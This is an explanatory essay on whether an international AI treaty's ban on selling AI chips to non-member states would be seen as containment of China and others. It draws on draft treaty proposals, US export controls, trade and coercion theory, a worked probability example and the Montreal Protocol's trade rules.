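# Would AI trade restrictions on states outside a treaty be seen as containment and deter them from joining?

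## What an AI treaty might deny to outsiders, and the two ways to read it

A non-party trade restriction is a treaty rule that forbids or limits members' trade in listed goods with states that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on the ozone layer, has such a rule for ozone-depleting chemicals. Some writers on AI policy want a future AI treaty to include one, under which members would refuse to sell AI chips, and perhaps computing time or AI models, to states that do not sign. No existing AI treaty has such a rule.

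A treaty rule against selling AI chips to outsiders is meant to encourage states to join, but it might give them a reason to stay out. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China under its own law, in a contest over who leads the field. Officials in Beijing, or in a capital that prefers not to take sides, could see the treaty rule as the same American policy with more countries enforcing it.

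### Free-riding, and what a trade bar does about it

If a group of states agreed to cap the size of the AI systems that anyone on their territory may train, they would give up some products and perhaps military uses, and would have to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres. The cap would also protect states outside the agreement, because a catastrophe caused by AI would not stop at the members' borders. Outsiders would get this protection without accepting the restrictions, which economists call free-riding. An outside state could also invite in the business that members had turned away. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven", after tax havens. He argues that members would not tolerate one, since it would undercut their security and their rules, and their companies would lose business to it.

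A trade bar affects a free-rider in two ways. It is an inducement, because it withholds something the outsider wants until it joins. It is also a form of denial, because an outsider that never joins is left without the equipment to do what the members have given up. Refusing a shipment does both, but the two aims call for different treaty terms. A drafter who mainly wants states to join will make the bar easy to lift and offer members generous benefits. If the main aim is to be sure that no outsider builds what the treaty forbids, the drafter will make the bar broad, start it early, and worry about members who might leave.

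How much free-riding a treaty can tolerate depends on its purpose. An agreement on common safety tests could probably work with some holdouts, but an agreement to keep a technology from existing at all fails if one capable state ignores it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, starts from this second case. They think that superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's methods. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of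 years. These are guesses from late 2025 about a fast-moving field, though the argument holds even if they are off by a good deal.

### Why chips

Models are a weak choice for a treaty to withhold, because once a company has published a model file, nobody can take it back. Scher and colleagues concede this about the powerful models already in circulation. Chips are a better choice because they are physical objects, are expensive, and come from very few places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors that go into them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

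Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal club of exporting states that agree on what to withhold from others. Each of the dual-use goods it controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three, and those firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

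Large numbers of AI chips are also expensive and hard to hide. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick in this literature, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a leading AI system needs thousands. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect detection to be difficult below 100. Stockpiling is of limited help to an outsider because, as Belfield points out, each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years. A ban on chips can also be narrow, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and his co-authors.

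All this makes AI chips a chokepoint, meaning a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. It is uncertain, though, how long replacement would take. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so an outsider can do more every year with the chips it has. Belfield, in 2024, thought a self-sufficient Chinese industry was years if not decades off. The inducement to join depends on that judgement, since a state that can make good chips at home loses little by staying outside.

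### A ban run from Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 paper includes a full draft agreement with a commentary on each article. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. This limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared and inspected facilities. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

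The council decides by consensus, and either the United States or China can veto the technical body's actions. Medium-sized training runs, starting at 10²² operations, need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors in any member state. Only the council can amend the agreement. Other members may send it recommendations, which it is "not obligated to adopt".

Article I of the draft lets only members own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It denies these to outsiders "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI sets the trade rules that put this into effect.

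| Goods | Sales between members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with the technical body's authorisation and tracking |

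The bottom row covers far more than AI chips. The draft counts as "advanced" any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. An outsider would therefore need the coalition's permission for much of its everyday chip supply.

The middle row matters more for a state that is thinking of joining. Membership would get it chips, but it would get the machines for making chips only if Washington and Beijing both consented, after weighing the risk that it might later leave. Scher and colleagues explain that a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry with the members' help, and then withdraw. A departing state must also give twelve months' notice, and in that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. An outsider could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre and use them over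 the internet, though the commentary mentions a ban on such rentals, and on outsiders' access to AI models, as possible additions.

The draft backs its trade rules with force. Article XII applies where there is credible evidence that a state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence or is about to. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these did not work, or in an emergency, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. Members must stop these actions once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone, and may not use them for conquest or regime change. Staying outside the agreement is not in itself grounds for attack. But Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the agreement's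 limits aims at superintelligence, and this would cover an outsider that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek's.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states to the treaty, "even if some are reluctant". They think states would join because of growing fear of AI, benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions where those are not enough. Their only evidence for this forecast is the influence of the two founders, and elsewhere they concede that strong states, including the other permanent members of the Security Council, will join only if it suits their security and their economies.

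### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

Belfield models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III of the NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that lack safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's agreement, set out in a paper dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, members would deny large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. In practice, a state would need domestic rules that the agency could certify, such as requiring AI companies to notify the government before a very large training run, protect models against theft, and run safety tests before release.

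He would introduce the controls in stages. Suppliers would first give each top-end chip a unique identity in a registry, then keep records of who holds it and submit to random audits. Later chips would carry security features that could, for instance, confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the treaty only in the last stage, and they could reassess a refused state if it came into compliance.

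This scheme is much milder than MIRI's. It covers a small class of goods and contains no plan for military action. Outsiders would also notice at once that its members, unlike MIRI's, would keep building the most advanced AI. In the same paper, Belfield explores a joint project by the United States and its allies to build such AI, and he counts the prospect of "a clear lead over any other project, such as a Chinese state-run project" among its attractions. The agreement would grow out of existing American export controls, which he says aim mainly to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end chips. He thinks the agency would probably have to operate without China because of the general hostility between the two governments, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage.

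Belfield anticipates several objections. Critics could say of the agreement, as they do of the NPT, that it draws an unfair line between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. China could see it as another hostile act. Belfield considers that not completely fair, arguing that the export controls cut off all access to advanced chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain it. That contrast has since weakened. By November 2026 the US had allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), so a strict treaty bar could now take away access that Chinese buyers already have.

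### Who founds the treaty

Whether a trade bar looks like containment of China depends first on whether China is inside the treaty. If the United States and its allies start the treaty without China, the states denying it chips would be the same ones that do so today, China would still be their main target, and they would keep working on AI themselves. A Chinese official could easily see that as containment. The founders' best answer is that China could regain access by joining, but this is only as credible as their promise to let it join.

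If the United States and China found the treaty together, that complaint disappears, since China sits on the council and helps decide whom to refuse. The outsiders are then middle powers such as India, Brazil or France, which have ambitions in AI but are not at the front. They could object to rule by two great powers. The comparison with the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, only partly holds, because MIRI's draft binds its founders to the same cap on training as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. But the founders keep the power to decide who may train, who gets chipmaking machines, and what the limits will be next year, so a middle power could accept every technical limit in the text and still object to the council.

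A treaty could pair the same trade bar with a different council, as a sister version of the text does. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same Article VI, with the same presumption of denial for outsiders. Its council has 15 seats. The permanent members of the Security Council hold five, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten, with an equitable spread across regions. Each seat has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. An international agency, rather than American and Chinese inspectors, reviews medium-sized training runs. This version would deny outsiders the same goods, but a middle power could expect some say in the treaty after joining.

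Taiwan fits neither arrangement well. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly join a treaty as a state if China had helped found it. If Taiwan counted as a non-member, the presumption of denial would apply to ASML's sales of machines to TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest the approach Taiwan takes to the NPT, which it has not joined. It declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in. Formally joining an AI treaty therefore need not be the only way to get the benefits of membership.

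### Two readings of the same refusal

Containment is a policy meant to hold back a rival's power whatever the rival does. An outsider that reads a trade bar as containment expects the founders to keep it in place even if the outsider complies with the treaty, while one that reads it as enforcement thinks the founders want compliance and would lift the bar once they had it. A refused shipment looks the same in both cases, and the outsider cannot find out which reading is right without complying. Its officials have to judge from other signs, such as what the founders have done before, whether they accept the same limits themselves, and who decides when the bar is lifted.

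Neither proposal's text settles which reading is right. In MIRI's draft, the rule on chips fits the enforcement reading well, because the presumption of denial becomes a presumption of approval once a state joins and accepts inspection. The rule on chipmaking equipment fits it badly, because a member in perfect compliance may still not get the equipment. Among the precedents for Article VI, Scher and colleagues' commentary lists CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their Cold War export controls against the communist bloc, and describes the recent American chip controls as "especially relevant". The commentary cites precedents only to show that such measures are practicable, but an official who already leaned towards the containment reading could still quote the list.

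Even if outsiders see the restrictions as containment, it does not follow that they will refuse to join. A government may be sure that the founders want to hold it back and join anyway, because it needs the chips or wants a vote on the rules. Belfield relies on something like this when he argues that states would have an incentive to take part once the regime was in place, whether or not they had agreed with it at first. Another government may accept that the restrictions are honest enforcement and still stay out, because it does not believe in the danger or will not allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Governments also sometimes complain of containment to get better terms. Angry statements are therefore some evidence that a government sees the restrictions as containment, but weak evidence that it will stay out. Measuring the effect on membership would require comparing how many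 states join a treaty with the restrictions and how many would have joined the same treaty without them.

### The controls that outsiders already know

Any treaty restrictions would follow four years of national export controls, which a government imposes under its own law. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputing items and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. On 17 October 2023 it extended the rules to less powerful chips and to more countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the number of countries at 43. BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment on 2 December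 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licence requirement with exemptions for close allies, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding that rule and would not enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by firms already on them. On 12 November, after trade talks with China, it suspended this "affiliates rule" until 10 November 2026, as Swanson reported in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The same rule formally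 ended the diffusion rule and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), set new licence requirements for Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and four countries in Southeast Asia.

BIS acted throughout on American authority, and no country could get off its lists by joining a treaty. According to the account of the October 2023 rules in Mondaq, BIS's primary concern was continued American leadership in AI, which fits the containment reading. The affiliates rule fits neither reading very well. Washington suspended it during a trade negotiation, which a government intent on containment would have been slow to do, and China's concessions in return did not include compliance with any rule about AI.

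## Theory: when denying trade brings states in and when it hardens them

Economists developed the case for trade restrictions mainly by studying environmental treaties. Most of the case against them comes from political scientists who study sanctions and threats. In the economists' models, an outside government weighs the cost of complying against the trade it would lose by staying out, and is sure that joining would restore that trade, whereas the political scientists start by assuming that the government doubts it would.

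### Joining pays once enough others have joined

Columbia University economist Scott Barrett showed in a 1997 model how a ban on trade with outsiders can tip countries into joining a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) gives a version with very little mathematics.

In the ordinary free-riding problem, N identical countries can each contribute to something that benefits all of them, such as a stable climate. Whatever the others do, each country gains some amount g by not contributing, because it keeps the benefit and saves the cost. Yet all of them would be better off if everyone contributed than if no one did.

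Now suppose that members of a treaty contribute, trade freely with each other and put up barriers against outsiders. The outsiders retaliate against the members and trade freely among themselves. Let t be what a country gains from free trade with one other country, compared with barriers on both sides. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins too gains free trade with those k and loses it with the remaining N − 1 − k. It also gives up g. Joining therefore pays when

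t × [k − (N − 1 − k)] > g, which is the same as k > (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t).

The right-hand side of the second expression is the tipping point. It is always more than half of the other countries, because with fewer than half inside, a country that joined would lose more trading partners than it gained. The extra term, g/(2t), is the number of further members needed to make up for losing the benefit of free riding, and it is small when trade is valuable. If trade is worth too little, the tipping point exceeds N − 1, and a country is better off staying out even when all the others have joined.

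In Barrett and Dannenberg's numerical example, a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. With five countries and both g and t equal to 3, the tipping point is 2.5, so a country does better by joining once at least three others have joined. If no others join, it scores 2 by joining and 17 by staying out. If all four others join, it scores 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. "Everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are both stable, because no country would gain by changing its choice alone. A government that thinks the others are as likely to join as not will stay out, because that is the safer choice.

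A treaty can remove the risk of signing early by taking effect only when the number of signatories reaches the tipping point. If too few countries sign, none of them has any obligations, and if enough do, every remaining outsider is better off joining.

The two economists tested this on 600 students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five over 25 rounds. In some groups, a single player could commit everyone to the linked game, in which trade depended on contributing. In others, the linked game began only if enough players voted for it (three of the five when trade was valuable, four when it was worth less), and those who voted for it had to contribute. When trade was valuable, 19 of 20 groups under each rule tried the linked game at some point. Fifteen of the 19 single-player groups coordinated very successfully, as did nearly all of the voting groups. When trade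 was worth less, all 20 single-player groups tried the linked game but fewer than half succeeded, whereas three-quarters of the voting groups tried it and succeeded. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed to coordinate kept failing or gave up the link. A majority vote without the duty to contribute did no better than the single-player rule, so the benefit seems to have come from knowing what the others were bound to do.

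This is decent evidence about coordination but no evidence about containment, because the players were anonymous equals who read nothing about trade in their instructions and had no reason to think the others wanted to hold them back.

The model also needs adjusting for chips, because it counts countries as if they were all alike, and very few countries sell AI chips or the machines that make them. If the five main supplier countries were all in a treaty, an outsider would lose most of its supply even if 150 other countries stayed out with it, since those countries have no such chips to sell. The tipping point could therefore be a very small number of members. China is the main exception. If it stayed outside and exported its own chips, the other holdouts could buy from it.

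### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus reached a more optimistic result using real economic data. He proposed that a group of countries each keep a minimum price on carbon emissions, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would not depend on the goods' carbon content, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

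He simulated the decisions of 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them. In one case, where all the other high-income countries had joined, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out of a club without penalties. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

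At a target price of $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried, did not bring every region in, and at middling tariffs the world average carbon price was lower than under a $50 target. Most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions that deeply, and with so few members the tariff hurt outsiders less. Willingness to join also varied, with Canada joining 88 percent of the simulated clubs that had a tariff, China 63 percent, India 53 percent and South Africa 45 percent. A treaty that requires more of its members needs a stronger penalty for staying out, and an AI treaty that capped training and put foreign inspectors in data centres would require a lot.

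Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against tariffs, and he wanted international trade law changed to forbid it. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this assumption the weak point of his analysis. They argue that a country holds back from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to do the same, so a promise not to answer a tariff with a tariff is not credible. In their model, joining may always be in a country's interest when retaliation is ruled out, but only above the tipping point, or never, when it is allowed.

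Unlike a refusal to sell, a modest tariff can also leave the country that charges it slightly better off, and Nordhaus relies on this to make his penalty believable. He contrasts it with sanctions that "penalize the penalizer", as when Europe acts against Russian energy companies and pays more for its own energy. A ban on chip exports is like those sanctions, because the members' own companies lose sales. But members of an AI treaty would have another reason to keep the ban, since it would stop restricted work from moving to outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly argues that outsiders believed the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade because the restrictions would have prevented production from shifting abroad, and that members therefore never had to apply them.

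In the same article, Barrett doubts that the approach transfers easily. A penalty has to be severe to change a government's mind about something costly, but threats are usually harder to believe the more severe they are. He also worries about legitimacy. Somebody has to decide what each country owes and what its punishment should be, and if the treaty seems unfair, trade restrictions may only start a trade war. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, it angered many countries without a seat there, who thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. An AI treaty with a council of two would invite the same complaint. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) simulates two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in how much environmental damage they suffer.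 An embargo on free-riders sometimes holds together an agreement that would otherwise fall apart, but for other parameter values it is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

All of these models leave out who the sponsors are. In Nordhaus's model, countries care about their own income and know that the tariff ends the day they join. If a state that buys chips could be equally sure that joining would end the restrictions, the economists' case for denying trade to bring states in would be strong, though it would still depend on the size of the penalty.

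### Networks that states want to leave

The chip bar depends on control of a chokepoint, and states have learned to fear that kind of control. In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) named the use of such control against others. They argue that many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few points end up with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over those points, and with domestic institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

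A ban on chip trade with outsiders is a clear case of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect would fall on members, because both treaty proposals require tracking and checks on chips. A treaty can't be enforced without the information these collect, but a hostile government could also use it to target a country's computing sites. Joining would therefore free a state from the chokepoint effect but expose it to the panopticon effect, a tradeoff that doesn't arise in the models of tariffs and carbon prices.

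Controlling a hub gives a state power only while other users find it hard to leave. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* describes this in terms of "exit costs", which may leave other users of the network with no alternative. How much a state will spend to leave depends on how much it fears being cut off. A second-rate chip industry is a poor investment for a government that expects to buy from abroad indefinitely, but it serves as insurance if the government expects to lose access. Farrell and Newman raise both the possible overuse of these tools and the strategies of targeted states. Each time the tools are used, other governments, including some that were never targets, see what might happen to them.

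Trade restrictions put the most pressure on outsiders on the first day, when they have no substitutes. States that join quickly never need to build any, but each year of denial gives those that hold out more reason to develop their own supply, and once they have it, they have less reason to join. Even a moderate fear of containment is enough to make a government develop its own supply if a cut-off would be very damaging.

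### Rivals expect the next demand

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, explains why rivals resist sanctions even when nobody breaks a promise. He models a government that threatens sanctions and another that must decide whether to give in. Both consider how much a deadlock would hurt them now and how often they expect to clash in future. If they expect many clashes, the target has more reason to resist, because conceding would give the other side an advantage in later disputes and might suggest that pressure works.

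*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that governments readily sanction adversaries but rarely get much for it, while they hesitate to sanction allies, who can make large concessions when sanctioned. If the same holds for chips, denying them to states outside the treaty would have the least effect on China, the country that the founders of a Western treaty would most want to bring in. It would work better on states that expect to stay on good terms with the founders, but those states might have joined with little pressure.

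A Chinese government could believe the treaty's terms and still refuse to join if joining meant that China stopped at the current level of AI while the United States kept more chips and better factories. This concern can keep a rival out even if it doesn't see the treaty as containment. Binding both sides to the same limits would reduce the concern but not remove it, since equal limits can preserve an existing US lead. Drezner's argument is about one government pressing another. An agreement among many states might look less like part of a rivalry between two, though how much less would depend on who ran it.

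Drezner (2003) also points out, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they begin. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the sanctions that are actually imposed will be mostly on stubborn targets, so their record of failure should be read with care. Similarly, states might join a treaty while its text was still being negotiated, and those left outside to face the trade bar would be unusually hard to move. Counting how many of them later gave in would understate what the clause had achieved. For China, however, the threat stage is already over, at least for the best chips. China has been under American controls since 2022, and a treaty bar would largely continue restrictions it has already adapted to.

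### A threat is also a promise

Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) comes closest to the containment reading. Coercion contains a threat ("if you refuse, we will punish you") and a promise ("if you comply, we will not"). Pauly calls the difficulty of making both believable the assurance dilemma. Preparing a severe punishment makes the threat more convincing, but it also makes the target suspect that it will be punished anyway. A target that expects to suffer either way has little reason to comply. In the concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly writes that the target must believe the pain is conditional on its own behaviour.

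Strong states that use coercion get their way only about a third of the time, Pauly (2024) reports in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. He thinks much of this failure occurs because targets lack assurance that complying will end the pressure. His cases are attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the 1990s, the United Nations kept sanctions on Iraq over a list of formal demands, but Washington also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and meeting the demands would not have satisfied that wish. Pauly argues from the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme that assurance can also succeed. These cases resemble AI restrictions in that states were told to give up a dangerous technology and accept inspection, but all four countries had far less power than China.

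*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that the credibility of a coercer's promise of restraint depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. Power would make such a promise from the founders of an AI treaty harder to believe, because they would still have the control over supply that makes their threat strong after the target had complied. A reputation for restraint takes time to earn, so the founders would have to start with the one they already had.

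Barrett describes a trade dispute in which the promise was easy to believe. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules allowed the European Union to offset the effect of the American tariffs with its own. The EU prepared a list that included citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Washington had no reason to suspect that Europe would keep taxing American goods just to weaken the United States. The case fits Pauly's explanation well, but it fits Drezner's equally well because the two sides were allies, so it cannot show which one accounts for the outcome.

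### A worked example

A small calculation shows how suspicion and lost trade combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for China or any other state.

Suppose a government outside the treaty believes there is an 80% chance that the treaty's sponsors want to contain it and a 20% chance that they only want compliance. The sponsors then refuse to sell it chips. Sponsors who wanted containment would refuse with 95% probability, and sponsors who only wanted compliance would refuse with 90% probability, since both need the ban.

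In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this, the sponsors want containment in 800 and compliance in 200. They refuse in 760 of the first group and 180 of the second, so a government that has seen a refusal is in one of 940 situations, and in 760 of those the sponsors want containment. Its belief that they want containment rises only from 0.80 to about 0.81 (760/940), because both kinds of sponsor usually refuse.

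Next, the sponsors accept a burdensome limit on their own conduct that others can check, such as an inspected cap on their own AI training. Suppose that sponsors who want compliance would do this with probability 0.7 and sponsors who want containment with probability 0.1, and that these chances do not depend on the earlier refusal. That leaves 126 of the 180 enforcement cases and 76 of the 760 containment cases, so the belief that the sponsors want containment falls to 76/202, or about 0.38. This step moves the belief much further than the refusal did because sponsors who want compliance are seven times as likely to take it.

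Whether the government joins depends on the stakes as well. Write p for its belief in the containment reading, and let it join if

B + (1 − p)D > C + pV.

B stands for the benefits of joining other than trade, such as a vote on the rules. D is the trade that it regains, which it gets only if the sponsors keep their word, so the formula multiplies it by 1 − p. C is the cost of compliance. V is the harm it would suffer from having exposed itself to a hostile sponsor, for instance by showing inspectors where its data centres are. Solving for p gives the highest level of suspicion at which it would still join:

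p < (B + D − C)/(D + V).

Let C be 4 and V be 5 throughout.

| Case | B | D | Joins if p is below | At p = 0.81 | At p = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 6 | 0.27 | Stays out | Stays out |
| More benefits besides trade | 3 | 6 | 0.45 | Stays out | Joins |
| Twice as much trade denied | 1 | 12 | 0.53 | Stays out | Joins |

At the starting values, the self-binding step greatly reduces the government's belief in containment, to 0.38, but the government still stays out because the limit is 0.27. Raising B from 1 to 3 lifts the limit to 0.45, and the government joins. Doubling the denied trade instead lifts the limit to 0.53, but a government whose belief in containment is still 0.81 would stay out. Denial alone would bring that government in only if D rose to about 37, six times its starting value.

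The formula also shows where economists and students of coercion disagree. If p is zero, the condition becomes B + D > C. This is roughly Nordhaus's model, in which a large enough penalty always works. If p is 1, the condition becomes B > C + V, and D drops out. A government that is certain of containment does not expect joining to restore the trade, so the amount of trade the treaty denies it does not affect its decision. Drezner's argument concerns C. A state that expects more conflict loses more by giving up a capability, so its C can be high even if it does not suspect containment at all.

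The example so far assumes that doubling the denial doesn't change the government's beliefs, which Pauly's dilemma suggests is too generous. Take another state whose p starts at 0.25, just low enough for it to join at the starting values. The sponsors now extend the bar to ordinary chips, which doubles D to 12 and raises the limit on p to 0.53. But suppose that sponsors who wanted containment would be four times as likely to impose so broad a bar as sponsors who wanted compliance. The state's p then rises to about 0.57, and it stays out, though it would have joined under the milder bar. With a ratio of three to one, p would have risen only to 0.50, and the state would have joined. Whether a tougher restriction brings a state in or keeps it out can depend on fairly small differences in how outsiders interpret it.

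### What the example leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is time. It treats D, the value of the trade a state would regain, as fixed, but D falls as the state builds substitutes, which China has been trying to do. In the second row of the table, the state joins because its suspicion, 0.38, is below the limit of 0.45. If domestic chips halve D from 6 to 3, the limit drops to 0.25 and the state stays out, although it is no more suspicious than before. Suspicion and substitution probably also reinforce each other. A government that expects containment spends more on its own industry, and once it has that industry, it loses less by staying out. If sponsors wait several years to bind themselves, the state may by then have too little to gain from joining, even if it believes them.

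D also depends on who else has joined, as in Barrett's model. It is large when every important chip supplier is a member and much smaller when one of them is outside and willing to sell. The example sets the value of staying out at zero, which leaves out the protection an outsider gets from other states' restraint and any risk that members would use force against it. It also allows only two kinds of sponsor. A real treaty might have one founder that wants compliance and another that wants to keep a rival behind, or one rule that fits the enforcement reading and another that does not.

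The calculation also assumed that sponsors seeking containment would bind themselves only one time in ten. A suspicious official might think that figure too low, because the limit may barely constrain sponsors who are already ahead, or because they may plan to abandon it later. If he raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, the same step lowers his belief that the sponsors want containment only from 0.81 to 0.71, and the state stays out in every row of the table. To change his mind, the step has to be one that he believes would set back sponsors seeking containment too much for them to fake it.

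## The Montreal Protocol: why China and India did not call its trade rules containment

The Montreal Protocol is the obvious test of whether trade restrictions on non-parties deter states from joining a treaty. Governments agreed it in September 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were halons, used to put out fires, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and as solvents for cleaning electronics. Every state eventually joined, though China and India stayed out for the first few years. They complained loudly, but mainly about cost, fairness and technology.

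### What Article 4 bans

In its 1987 wording, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4* begins by requiring members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from any state outside the treaty within a year of the treaty taking effect. That happened in January 1989, so the ban started in January 1990. It threatened outsiders' export markets, whereas a treaty bar on AI chips would threaten their supply of chips.

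The 1987 treaty banned developing-country members from exporting the controlled chemicals to non-members from 1993, but it did not ban exports by rich members, which made nearly all of these chemicals. Rich members instead faced an accounting rule, described in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The treaty limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-members, so every ton it sold them used up part of its own allowance. This gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 then added an export ban for all members.

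Article 4 also covered finished goods. Members drew up a list of six kinds of product containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to stop importing these goods from non-members. They never made such lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producing countries had joined, and members thought the effort of making the lists would outweigh any benefit to the ozone layer.

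Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated these clauses, wanted them to cover goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, too. He had electronics in mind, since manufacturers washed semiconductors in CFCs. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he recalls that the Montreal meeting settled for a study of whether such a ban was feasible. In 1993, a technical panel told the members that manufacturers used CFCs in making a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. Laboratories could detect traces in some of these at great expense, but would find none in electronics cleaned with CFCs. The panel judged the cost of testing far greater than the benefit, and the members dropped the idea, though they asked the panel to look at it again from time to time.

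Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making or using the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies or export credits for them. Neither rule applied to equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes, so a state outside the treaty could still buy the means to do without CFCs.

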